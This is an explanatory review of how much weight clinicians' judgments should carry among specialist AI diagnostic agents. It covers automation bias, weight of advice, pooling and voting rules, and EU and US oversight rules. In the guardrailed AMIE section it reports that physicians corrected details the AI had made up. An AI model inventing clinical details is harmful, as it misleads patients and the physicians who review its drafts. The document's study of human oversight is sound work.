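# How much weight a clinician's judgment should have among AI agents in diagnosis, and what this does to automation bias

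## Clinicians, specialist AI agents and automation bias

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice while they are making a decision about a patient. A simple example is an alert that appears when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly. Newer systems use artificial intelligence to read images, estimate risks or propose diagnoses. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) write in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* that physicians must still make the final decision, for ethical and legal reasons.

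US law regulates some of this software less strictly than other medical technology. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed certain decision support functions from the legal definition of a medical device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The exemption does not cover software that analyzes medical images, such as a diagnostic system that reads scans, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the law firm Cooley's summary of the FDA guidance.

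A laboratory analyzer gives the clinician a number to interpret, but current AI systems also supply the interpretation. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that their suggestions enter the clinician's deliberation directly. Unlike a potassium level, a proposed diagnosis competes with the clinician's own opinion, so somebody has to decide how much weight to give each opinion. The problem grows when the advice comes from several specialist agents, which are AI components that each handle one role or one kind of data in a diagnosis, such as imaging or laboratory results.

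### How a multi-agent system handles a case

*MDAgents*, which Kim, Park and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, describes an early system of this kind. Its agents are copies of a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-4 in most of the experiments, each with different instructions. One agent acts as a moderator in the role of a general practitioner and rates the complexity of the medical question as low, moderate or high. A recruiter agent then chooses the specialists.

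The rating determines how the system handles the question. For a simple question, a single agent in the role of a primary care physician answers. For a moderate one, each recruited specialist agent gives an initial answer. Every agent then receives the others' opinions and can message another agent of its choice, under an instruction to make its case convincingly and briefly. The program compares the answers after each round. If they still differ, the moderator writes feedback for each agent, and another round can begin, up to a fixed limit. The most complex questions go through a sequence of teams, each of which writes a report for the teams after it. At the end, a decision-making agent reads the whole conversation, or the reports, and produces one answer.

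Kim and colleagues illustrate the process with an image of a myelolipoma, a benign tumor of fat and bone marrow tissue. The pathologist, radiologist and endocrinologist agents classified the finding as fibrosis, while the surgeon and oncologist agents classified it as hemorrhage. A majority vote would have produced fibrosis. The moderator chose hemorrhage, on the grounds that it fitted the visible features better and that bleeding is a well-known complication of these tumors. The surgeon had no larger preassigned weight than the pathologist, and the moderator weighted their opinions by assessing the arguments. The procedure is therefore flexible, but it is hard to predict whose opinion will prevail.

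Kim and colleagues tested the system on 50 questions from each of ten datasets, and it had the highest accuracy on seven. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, it scored 88.7% with GPT-4, against 83.9% for the best single-agent method. That lead is only two or three answers out of 50, so it is weak evidence. A run on the full MedQA set of 1,273 questions is more convincing. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, the system scored 83.6%, against 80.2% for the best competing group method and 77.2% for the best single-agent method. With GPT-4, accuracy peaked at three agents.

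Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the sequence of steps is still a good guide to how such systems work. Other designs differ mainly in how they select agents and reuse past work. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (Berger, Khanna and colleagues, 2025) covers several systems, including KG4Diagnosis, MedAide and MDTeamGPT. In KG4Diagnosis, a general practitioner agent sorts cases and passes them to specialists. MedAide activates specialists by matching the query to stored examples of what users want. MDTeamGPT stores correct answers and reasoning from earlier consultations.

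MDAgents provides limited evidence about clinicians. No human takes part in its decisions (the "primary care clinician" is a language model), and it answers multiple-choice questions, whereas a real diagnosis develops through an exchange with the patient. The results are therefore relevant to how to combine agents, but they don't show what happens when a doctor joins the group.

Agreement among the agents can also be misleading. Kim and colleagues used entropy to measure how far the agents' answers converged, testing Google's Gemini-Pro (Vision) on 30 questions per dataset. Entropy is H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the share of agents that give answer x. A three-to-two split like the one over the myelolipoma has an entropy of about 0.97, and unanimity has an entropy of 0. Entropy fell over the rounds of discussion for every type of question, but it would fall just as far if all five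 agents settled on the wrong answer. Agreement that reflects shared errors or mutual influence rather than separate evidence is false consensus. The risk looks especially serious when the "specialists" are one model with different instructions, because the pathologist and the surgeon may both repeat the model's errors about a disease.

### Automation bias and the opposite fault

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough, even when it conflicts with other evidence or one's own correct judgment. The idea comes from aviation research in the 1990s. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots in simulated flights and described the bias as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching vigilantly for information. The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there, which suggests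 that people's later reports of whether they checked are unreliable.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its incorrect recommendations. In a simulated flight task, 80 students tracked a moving target, watched gauges and responded to waypoints on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenter told them that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the instruments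 contradicted the aid's recommendation, and the students followed the aid 3.92 times on average.

Too much trust in the aid does not explain these results very well. The students followed it even though they underrated it, believing it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. The aid also improved their overall performance, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. In medicine too, a system can cause new errors through automation bias and still be worth having, so removing it is not an obvious remedy.

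Researchers later found the same two errors among users of clinical software. In a 2017 experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct decision support reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support increased them by 86.6%. Some participants acted on false alerts, and others overlooked dangerous prescriptions because no alert had appeared. Omission errors are arguably harder to guard against, since a wrong recommendation gives the doctor something to disagree with. When several agents all fail to mention a finding, the doctor may be reassured that nothing is wrong.

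The opposite fault is rejecting correct advice. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 work on automation called relying on it too much "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse". *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (October 2026) traces the current debate partly to that work.

Küper and colleagues show how large the second fault can be. In 2023 they asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, first unaided and then with advice the dermatologists believed came from an AI. The researchers had created the advice themselves and made it wrong for five images, so the results don't describe any particular AI model. In 1,384 instances, a dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, but the dermatologist's final answer was correct in only 139 of these (about 10%). The study counted an answer as correct only if it lay clearly on the correct side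 of a sliding scale, so some of the other answers may have moved in the right direction without going far enough.

Both faults appear in the wider literature. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review from June 2026, found that ten of 57 studies described over-reliance or related biases. It also found reports of clinicians dismissing alerts or refusing to adopt the tools. Correcting one fault can easily worsen the other. If a hospital teaches its doctors to distrust the AI, they will presumably make fewer commission errors but reject more good advice.

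Sánchez describes two patterns of reliance on AI as the ends of a spectrum. Clinicians with calibrated reliance think of possible diagnoses before looking at the AI's suggestion. They then weigh the suggestion alongside the other evidence, and if it conflicts with their own view, they check why. Clinicians with uncalibrated reliance start from the AI's suggestion and defer to it when it conflicts with their own view. No study has sorted real clinicians into these patterns. A practical version of the calibrated pattern is the independent first judgment, a diagnosis the clinician records before seeing any AI output.

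### Measuring how much a clinician counts

Suppose a patient arrives at a hospital short of breath and may have a pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in an artery of the lung. The decision threshold is 0.5, so the hospital acts as if the patient has an embolism at or above that probability. The clinician examines the patient and estimates the probability at 0.20. Three specialist AI agents give higher estimates. The imaging agent gives 0.80, the laboratory agent gives 0.75, and the history agent, which uses the patient's record and account of the symptoms, gives 0.70. The mean of the three agents' estimates is 0.75.

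The clinician now sees the agents' estimates and reconsiders. Psychologists measure the size of the change with the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves after seeing it:

a = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A clinician who ignores the agents has a = 0, and one who adopts their mean has a = 1. A clinician who moves halfway has a = 0.5 and ends at 0.20 + 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.20) = 0.475. The estimated probability has more than doubled but is still just below the threshold, so the diagnosis remains "no embolism". The diagnosis would change at a weight of advice of about 0.55. A study that records only final diagnoses can therefore miss a lot of the agents' influence, and a small difference in deference can sometimes change the diagnosis.

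*An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022) indicates realistic values. The researchers asked 283 palliative care professionals to estimate the probability that patients with advanced cancer would survive two weeks, before and after receiving advice. All the advice came from PiPS-B14, a validated prognostic algorithm. Half the participants knew this, and the other half believed a clinician from another profession had supplied it. The average weight of advice was 0.44 for the algorithm and 0.31 for the supposed colleague, although the researchers had told the first group that the algorithm was only as accurate as a doctor or nurse. Either value would leave the embolism estimate below 0.5.

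The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, so Bruun and colleagues had to exclude those answers. It probably also varies with the size of the disagreement. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (2022) recounts early research in which people gave less weight to advice the further it was from their own estimate. The embolism agents' estimates are far from the clinician's, so a = 0.5 may be somewhat high. Most importantly, the measure doesn't account for whether the advice is correct, so a clinician who moves halfway towards bad advice scores the same as one who moves halfway towards good advice. If the patient has no clot and the agents persuade the clinician to treat one, that is a commission error. If there is a clot and the clinician stays at 0.20, the clinician has rejected correct advice.

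Bruun and colleagues and Küper and colleagues each studied a single adviser. Three agents that agree might influence a clinician more than one would, and that would be justified if each had separate evidence. If their agreement is a false consensus, it amounts to a single opinion.

The weight of advice describes how much one person's opinion changes. In a system that combines opinions by a rule, formal weight is the share of influence that the rule assigns to a participant's stated opinion. Effective weight is the share of influence that the participant's own judgment, formed before seeing the others, has on the result. The two can differ. If the clinician looks at the agents' estimates and then changes 0.20 to 0.475, the agents influence the result twice, through their own share and through the clinician's revised number. The original 0.20 then has less influence than the clinician's formal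 weight. Measuring the difference requires a record of the clinician's independent first judgment.

### Four views on the clinician's weight

There are four main views on how much the clinician's 0.20 should count. The first is that the clinician should hear the agents and then decide, without being bound by a formula. The second is that everyone's weight, including the clinician's, should depend on measured accuracy. The third is that the agents should handle ordinary cases and the system should send a clinician only those that meet a set condition, such as high uncertainty, which is called escalation. The fourth is that there should be a minimum human weight, a lower limit on the clinician's formal weight that applies regardless of measured accuracy.

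People who hold these views may disagree about values, such as who should answer for a mistake, but much of the dispute depends on three questions of fact. The first is how often clinicians follow AI advice when it is wrong. If they nearly always do, giving them the final decision offers little protection. The second is what their judgment adds to the agents'. Guaranteeing clinicians a share of the decision is much easier to defend if there is complementarity, meaning that the clinician and the AI together do better than either alone. The third is which designs reduce automation bias without also leading clinicians to reject correct advice.

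## The view that the clinician should decide after hearing the agents

Of the four views, this is the closest to how hospitals already work. A physician who consults a radiologist and a cardiologist reads both opinions and decides, without a formula for how much each one counts. On this view, specialist agents are additional consultants. They can argue with each other and recommend a diagnosis, but the clinician makes the decision, and only the clinician's judgment has formal weight.

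The first argument for this view is that the clinician may have information the agents lack. In the embolism example, the clinician can listen to the patient's lungs, check the legs for swelling that might suggest a clot, and ask another question when an answer sounds odd. The patient might mention that the same breathlessness came on last winter, when another hospital treated it as heart failure. That would be a good reason for an estimate as low as 0.20, and the agents may not have that history.

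*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a real clinic. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients of a primary care practice in Boston had a text conversation with AMIE before an urgent care appointment. AMIE, a diagnostic system from Google that ran on Gemini 2.5 models, was the only AI adviser. The clinicians who saw the patients could read the conversation and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, but not the management plan it had also drafted. Other physicians then rated the diagnoses and plans for 98 patients without knowing which came from the AI. Their ratings showed no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

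AMIE could not examine patients or open their health records. Brodeur and colleagues think this probably led it to consider a broader range of diagnoses and so to propose less economical tests. Their result supports the argument from missing information, but the result may not last, because a later system could read the records. The comparison also favored the clinicians, because they had AMIE's conversation with the patient as well as their own. In two cases, AMIE's conversation showed that the patient wanted to discuss something other than the reason for the visit given in the chart. The argument is therefore strongest for facts that someone can learn only in person.

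Estimates of probability also leave out the patient's wishes. Doctors usually treat an embolism with anticoagulants, which prevent further clots but can cause serious bleeding. Let p be the probability that the patient has a clot, B the benefit of treating a patient who has one, and H the harm of treating a patient who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, or when p is above H / (H + B). A threshold of 0.5 assumes that B and H are equal. A patient who has had a brain bleed might consider H twice as large as B, which raises the threshold to about 0.67. Software could do this calculation given B and H, but finding those values takes a conversation, and many patients would presumably want to have it with a person.

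Another argument is that it's unfair to blame people for decisions they did not control, so if clinicians are going to answer for a diagnosis, they should make it. Gitau (2026), who researches the automatic classification of bone marrow cells, argues in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that the clinical expert should have both the authority to decide and the accountability for the decision. Gitau cites the World Health Organization's principle that the final decision should remain with humans. But Gitau considers it unresolved whether the clinician, the developer or the hospital is responsible when an AI-assisted diagnosis harms a patient, and the argument would be somewhat weaker if the law put most of the liability on developers.

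Aiersilan (2026) also wants the physician to have the final say, but proposes in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* that the law treat the physician and the AI as a single responsible unit. In Aiersilan's workflow, the patient's data go directly to both the physician and the AI, so the physician never depends on the AI's account of the case. This direct access matters for the whole view, because a clinician who knows only what the agents have reported can add little when making the final decision.

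### Redirecting the debate: MDT-Room

*Within the MDT Room* (Kuai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes MDT-Room, a system designed for clinicians who want to take part in the agents' discussion before they decide. It is named after the multidisciplinary team meetings where specialists discuss difficult cases. The researchers first interviewed eight clinicians who had tried an existing multi-agent system on rare diseases. All eight had trouble following what each agent had concluded and on what evidence. One complained that by the time she noticed an agent had misread a test, it had already produced several more suggestions based on the mistake.

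In MDT-Room, the clinician first describes the case in ordinary prose. Qwen3-Max, a language model from Alibaba, sorts the description into items such as symptoms, laboratory results and imaging findings, and the clinician corrects the list. The clinician then chooses which specialist agents will debate the case in rounds.

The screen has three panels. One lists the patient's data, with colored badges beside each item showing which agents have relied on it and for which diagnosis. The middle panel has a card for each agent, showing its current diagnosis and whether that diagnosis has changed since the last round. The third panel lists the disagreements between agents, divided into active and resolved.

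The clinician can step in at any point. If the cardiology agent has misread a blood test, the clinician selects the test, types an instruction and sends both to that agent alone. The agent revises its answer in a new round, and the earlier rounds remain available for comparison. The clinician decides on the diagnosis.

In the embolism case, if all three agents gave high estimates because of the same line in the record, the badges would show the clinician that their agreement rested on one piece of evidence. The badges wouldn't reveal an error that the agents share because they run on the same model.

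Kuai and colleagues tested MDT-Room with 12 participants, each of whom worked through one case with it and another with a simpler version. The simpler version used the same model and agents, but it showed the discussion as one long transcript and did not let participants direct a correction to a particular agent. Participants rated both versions on scales from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | MDT-Room | Transcript | p-value |
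|---|---|---|---|
| Following how the agents' opinions changed | 6.17 | 3.75 | < 0.001 |
| Seeing why agents disagreed | 5.58 | 3.25 | 0.004 |
| Correcting a specific agent | 5.83 | 3.67 | 0.004 |
| Understanding the reasoning overall | 5.33 | 4.75 | 0.250 |
| Confidence in the diagnosis | 5.67 | 5.42 | 0.531 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 3.83 | 5.42 | 0.015 |

All 12 participants preferred MDT-Room. The gains were clearest on tasks that the panels were built to support. Overall understanding and confidence didn't rise significantly, but a study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate effect. The participants were young, averaging about 27, and Kuai and colleagues recruited only people who were familiar with the two cases.

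More importantly, although each participant had to reach a working diagnosis, the study does not report how many were right or how often the agents led someone into an error. A clinician can feel in control of a debate and still follow it to the wrong answer, so the ratings are weak evidence about automation bias.

The interviews are more suggestive. Seven participants described starting with their own diagnosis and then opening the cards of agents that agreed or disagreed with it. This is close to an independent first judgment, though MDT-Room does not prompt anyone to record one. Four others described looking first at the final consensus and tracing back how the agents had reached it, which lets the group's answer influence how they interpret everything they read afterwards. The "resolved" list carries a similar risk. It saves reading time, but if the agents agree on a mistake, the system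 lists it as needing no further attention.

### Approving the draft: guardrailed AMIE

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) gave the physician a later and smaller part. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* describes guardrailed AMIE, a multi-agent version of Google's system that runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents divide the work by task, not by medical specialty. The guardrail bars them from giving a patient individual medical advice, including any diagnosis or treatment recommendation.

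A dialogue agent interviews the patient by text. It first takes a general history, then forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to tell them apart. At the end it summarizes what it has gathered and asks the patient to correct any mistakes. A guardrail agent checks every message for medical advice before the patient sees it, and can revise a message up to three times. After the interview, another agent writes a clinical note containing the patient's account, the objective findings, the likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.

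A primary care physician then reviews the case at a convenient time. The physician sees the transcript, the note and the draft on one screen, can edit the last two, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient hears no diagnosis until the physician has approved one.

Vedadi and colleagues tested this with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, 20 early-career primary care physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews under the same ban on advice. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the cases without knowing whether an AI or a person had prepared them, and a separate panel of physicians rated the results.

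The first diagnosis on the AI's list was correct in 81.7% of scenarios by an automated rating, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The human groups had no training in this unfamiliar way of working, so the gap probably exaggerates the AI's advantage. Reviewing a case also took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

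The physicians' edits improved the rated quality of guardrailed AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and lowered it in 13. In 43.3% of cases, the panel thought that the physician had not edited the message to the patient appropriately. Vedadi and colleagues mention that regression towards the mean could explain part of this, since a good draft has more room to get worse. The ratings may also have missed some of what the physicians contributed. The physicians consistently corrected details that the AI had made up, and they improved its follow-up recommendations.

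This result casts some doubt on the idea that a physician's signature makes an AI's diagnosis safer. It is weaker evidence against letting clinicians decide, because the study's design removed most of the reasons for doing so. The reviewing physician never met the patient, could not examine them, and knew only what the patient interview had brought out. When interviewed afterwards, reviewers said they had wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient.

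The trial also doesn't measure automation bias. The reviewers approved 93.3% of guardrailed AMIE's messages, with or without edits, and the same share of those from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They didn't know which messages came from AMIE, so any deference was to a finished draft rather than to a machine. They also didn't record their own diagnoses before reading the note, so it is impossible to calculate how much the draft influenced them.

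### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives in its current form, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, and stop it. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on it, which the Act calls automation bias.

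These provisions guarantee the clinician a power to override, but they don't require the clinician to form an opinion first or even to look closely at the case. A hospital could let a weighted vote settle most diagnoses and arguably still comply, as long as a clinician could reverse the result. Article 14 is therefore compatible with all four views. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal, since a doctor may know about the bias and still be subject to it.

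Another difficulty, analyzed in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), is that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between AI providers and the organizations that use their systems. This matters in medicine because a developer can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many cases a radiologist has to read in an hour.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. In *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the law firm Cuatrecasas explains that the 2026 amendments postponed them from the general date of August 2, 2026. Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment and education, now have until December 2, 2027. AI in products covered by EU safety legislation has until August 2, 2028, and this would include a diagnostic system that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device. The main stages of implementation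 should also be complete by August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA's 2026 guidance explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The exemption does not cover software that analyzes scans, so the imaging agent in the embolism case would not qualify, however well it explained its recommendations.

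The American condition concerns what a clinician can check, and Article 14 concerns what a clinician can override, but neither requires evidence that clinicians actually catch the software's mistakes.

### What jurors expect

Fear of a lawsuit may affect clinicians more than either set of rules. Aiersilan writes that a physician could be liable both for following a wrong AI recommendation and for failing to use an accurate tool that was available. Physicians therefore need to show that they decided carefully, whether or not they followed the AI.

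In a March 2026 experiment that indicates what might count as careful, 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had worked with AI. About 75% found a failure in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the images only once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read them both before and after seeing the AI's result.

This gives radiologists a legal incentive to make and record their own reading before they look at the AI's. Doing so is also good practice, because a hospital needs independent first readings to find out how much the AI influences its doctors.

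The incentive is imperfect, though, because it rewards the appearance of two readings. A radiologist could glance at the images, write "no abnormality" and wait for the AI. A second reading also takes time, which the department may have bought the AI to save. A written first opinion could also put pressure on the radiologist to give way, because if they keep disagreeing with the AI and turn out to be wrong, the file will show that they were warned. And the protection is only partial, since more than half of the jurors found against the radiologist even with two readings.

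A juror's verdict also doesn't show whether the second procedure produces better diagnoses. Finding that out requires trials with clinicians, such as those that compare AI as a first and a second opinion or test statements that remind doctors of their responsibility. These trials are discussed later, under designs that reduce automation bias.

### The objection from effective weight

The main objection is that the agents may in effect decide the diagnosis even when only the clinician has the formal authority to do so. In the embolism case, the clinician has a formal weight of 1 and the agents have none. Yet the agents' advice changes the diagnosis to "embolism" once the clinician's weight of advice, a, exceeds about 0.545. The clinician's own first judgment has an effective weight of 1 − a, so by then it accounts for less than 46% of the result.

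A clinician who starts out closer to the threshold can cross it with less deference. In the trial by Bruun and colleagues, professionals gave an algorithm an average weight of 0.44. At that weight, a clinician who began at 0.31, thinking a clot fairly unlikely, would end at just over 0.50 and diagnose one.

The agents' errors can get through even when the clinician is free to override them, can check their reasoning and signs the diagnosis voluntarily. In the Boston clinic, clinicians who had looked at AMIE's output reported that it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57% of cases. That figure includes changes for the better, but it shows how much influence an AI can have when it only advises. Physicians who supervised the AMIE conversations warned about over-reliance and about anchoring, which means sticking too closely to the first diagnosis one hears. Gitau worries that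 as AI takes over routine analysis, pathologists may lose the practice they need to recognize its errors, which would weaken their check on it over the years.

Those who think the clinician should decide last reply that a clinician can be right to change an estimate after hearing the agents. Suppose the imaging agent points out a gap in the contrast dye inside a lung artery that the clinician had overlooked. The clinician should then raise the estimate from 0.20 to well above 0.5, and a rule that held it near 0.20 would preserve a mistake. Hearing the agents would have little point if the clinician were never supposed to change a diagnosis because of them.

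The stronger part of the reply is that a clinician can give the agents a different weight in each case. The weight should be close to 1 if the imaging agent has found a clot, but close to 0 if the clinician discovers that the agent has been analyzing last year's scan. A formula with fixed weights treats the two cases alike, and even one that adjusts to the agents' stated confidence can't account for the scan's age unless someone enters it.

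This reply works only if clinicians move further towards good advice than towards bad. If they move about halfway whatever the quality of the advice, they are in effect applying a fixed formula, probably less consistently than a computer would. Supporters can try to make clinicians more discerning through design. Gitau, for example, recommends showing the AI's confidence, requiring clinicians to confirm its recommendations explicitly, making it easy to disagree, and auditing the errors. But if these measures fail, the argument from responsibility cannot justify this view on its own. A patient benefits from having a person who can explain a diagnosis and answer for it, but that person also needs to have had a real chance of getting it right.

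## The view that weights should follow measured accuracy

If clinicians in effect apply a formula to the agents' advice, hospitals could openly choose a better one. A computer would combine the opinions of doctors and machines, weighting each by how often its source had been right on similar cases.

A patient needs the right diagnosis, whoever makes it. In a meeting, an opinion can win because the speaker is senior or argues well, and neither is strong evidence of accuracy. Similarly, the moderator in MDAgents weighed the specialists' arguments, so an agent that wrote persuasively could gain influence without being right more often. Weights based on the accuracy of past diagnoses would avoid this, because writing persuasively doesn't improve an agent's record. And if doctors turn out to be better than the agents at recognizing heart failure, their opinion on it should count for more.

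Proponents of this view also have an unusual answer to automation bias. The clinician records a first judgment before seeing the agents' advice, and so has no chance to defer to it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares combining independent human and AI judgments with giving people AI advice, and concludes that combining independent judgments is more accurate. However, the design it tests brings in another person when the first one disagrees with the AI, rather than taking a weighted average.

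### Averaging the estimates

The simplest rule is the linear pool, a weighted average of the participants' probabilities:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights add up to 1. In the embolism case, with equal weights of 0.25, the clinician's 0.20 and the agents' 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 average to 0.61. That is above the threshold of 0.5, so the hospital would act as if there were a clot, against the clinician's opinion.

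The logarithmic pool raises each participant's odds, p / (1 − p), to the power of that participant's weight and multiplies the results. The four estimates correspond to odds of 0.25, 4, 3 and 2.33, whose product is 7. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the fourth root of 7, or about 1.63, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62.

The two rules nearly agree here, but they diverge when one participant is very confident. If the imaging agent had given 0.99 instead of 0.80, the linear pool would give 0.66 and the logarithmic pool 0.78. An estimate of exactly 0 would force the logarithmic pool to 0 whatever the other estimates were. The logarithmic pool is therefore a good choice only if the participants are well calibrated, meaning that about 99 in 100 patients they give 0.99 have the disease.

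Taking the root keeps the result between the lowest and highest estimates. If all four participants had completely separate evidence, and the probability of a clot was 0.5 beforehand, multiplying the odds without taking the root would be correct. The odds would then be 7 to 1, a probability of 0.88, which is higher than any single estimate. If the agents' agreement is a false consensus, 0.88 is too high.

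All of these rules also depend on the clinician not having seen the agents' estimates. If the clinician first moves halfway towards them, from 0.20 to 0.475, the linear pool gives 0.68, and the clinician's original estimate has an effective weight of only 0.125, half the clinician's formal weight.

### Voting by accuracy

Equal weights don't reflect how accurate each participant has been. Suppose the clinician has been right in 75% of past cases, the imaging and laboratory agents in 80% each, and the history agent in 70%. If each participant only votes for or against an embolism, the best weight for a vote under certain assumptions is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is now the participant's accuracy.

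| Participant | Accuracy | log(p / (1 − p)) | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.23 |
| Imaging agent | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| Laboratory agent | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| History agent | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.18 |

A participant with an accuracy of 0.80 is right four times for every time it is wrong, so its vote should multiply the odds of the diagnosis it supports by four. Multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so each vote's weight is the logarithm of the participant's odds of being right. A participant with an accuracy of 0.5 gets a weight of zero because its vote is no better than a coin toss. On this view, a clinician with a bad record should not be guaranteed a minimum weight.

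In the embolism case, the agents outvote the clinician by about 3.6 to 1.1. The combined odds are about 12 to 1, or a probability of 0.93. The clinician would need an accuracy above 97% to outvote all three agents alone.

The shares in the table are also a poor guide to how much each vote affects the diagnosis. If the imaging and laboratory agents agree, they decide the result, because their combined weight is larger than that of the clinician and the history agent. If they disagree, their votes cancel out and the clinician decides, because the clinician outweighs the history agent. The history agent's vote therefore never changes the diagnosis, despite its share of 0.18. The system is effectively a simple majority vote among the other three, in which the clinician's 0.23 counts as much as either agent's 0.29. When the records are this similar, the shares matter only slightly more in a linear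 pool, where using them in place of equal weights raises the result from 0.61 to 0.63.

The figure of 0.93 depends on strong assumptions. The most important is that the participants' errors are independent, meaning that one agent being wrong about a patient does not change the chance that another is wrong too. If the three agents always made the same errors, their votes would amount to one vote with an accuracy of about 0.80, and the probability would fall to 0.57. The rule also assumes that half of such patients have a clot. If only one in five does, the probability falls from 0.93 to 0.76. Finally, the rule assumes that each participant is equally accurate whether or not there is a clot, which is rarely true of doctors or tests.

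### Allowing for different kinds of error

A confusion matrix removes the last of these assumptions. This table shows, for each true diagnosis, how often a person gave each possible answer. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) calculates each cell as the fraction of past patients with true diagnosis i to whom the clinician gave diagnosis j.

Suppose the embolism clinician has a record of 200 patients, half of them with a clot. The clinician correctly said "embolism" for 70 of the 100 who had one and "no embolism" for 80 of the 100 who didn't. Overall accuracy is still 0.75, but the two answers now carry different amounts of information. The clinician is 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5 times as likely to say "embolism" when there is a clot as when there isn't, and 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 times as likely to say "no embolism".

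Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by whichever of these ratios applies. If the imaging agent puts the probability of embolism at 0.80, the odds are 4 to 1. If the clinician then says "no embolism", the odds become 4 × 0.375 = 1.5, a probability of 0.60. If the clinician says "embolism", the odds become 4 × 3.5 = 14, a probability of 0.93.

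Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) developed this method in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*. It is practical because the clinician only has to name a diagnosis, not estimate a probability. The AI's probabilities must be reliable, however, because Bayes' rule uses them as given. Correcting them may not require much data. In one test of GoogLeNet, an early image-recognition network, ten labeled examples reduced the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy from 7.4 to 4.6 percentage points on the least distorted photographs.

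The method still assumes that, among patients with the same true diagnosis, the clinician's errors are unrelated to the AI's. That is doubtful when, for example, a clot is very small, because both could easily miss it.

### Mixed groups of physicians and language models

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested accuracy weights on 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors diagnose practice cases and then see a vetted solution. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers, each either a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses. Newer models have since replaced all five.

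No physician saw a model's answer. The researchers formed the mixed groups afterwards, by computer, so automation bias could not affect the results.

The cases had no fixed set of answers, so the researchers needed a way to tell when two diagnoses named the same disease in different words. Their program first removed differences such as plurals and British spelling. It then looked for an exact match in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that gives all the synonyms of a disease the same code. It found one for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, the program chose the SNOMED CT entry closest in meaning, as measured by a language model trained on medical texts. For example, "HIV disease" became "HIV infection". The researchers also tried this second method on diagnoses with exact matches, and the two methods agreed 99.4% of the time.

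A diagnosis then scored one point if a participant listed it first, half a point if second, a third of a point if third, and so on. The program multiplied these points by the participant's weight and added up the results across the group.

Every participant began with a weight of 1. After a training case, the weight of each participant that got it right rose by the fraction of the group that got it wrong. In a group of four, a participant that was right when the other three were wrong gained 0.75, and nobody gained anything when all four were right. The weights therefore reflected both how often a participant was right and how often it was right when others were wrong. The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest.

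Each model received its own weight, but the physicians shared one because many had diagnosed too few cases to calculate individual weights.

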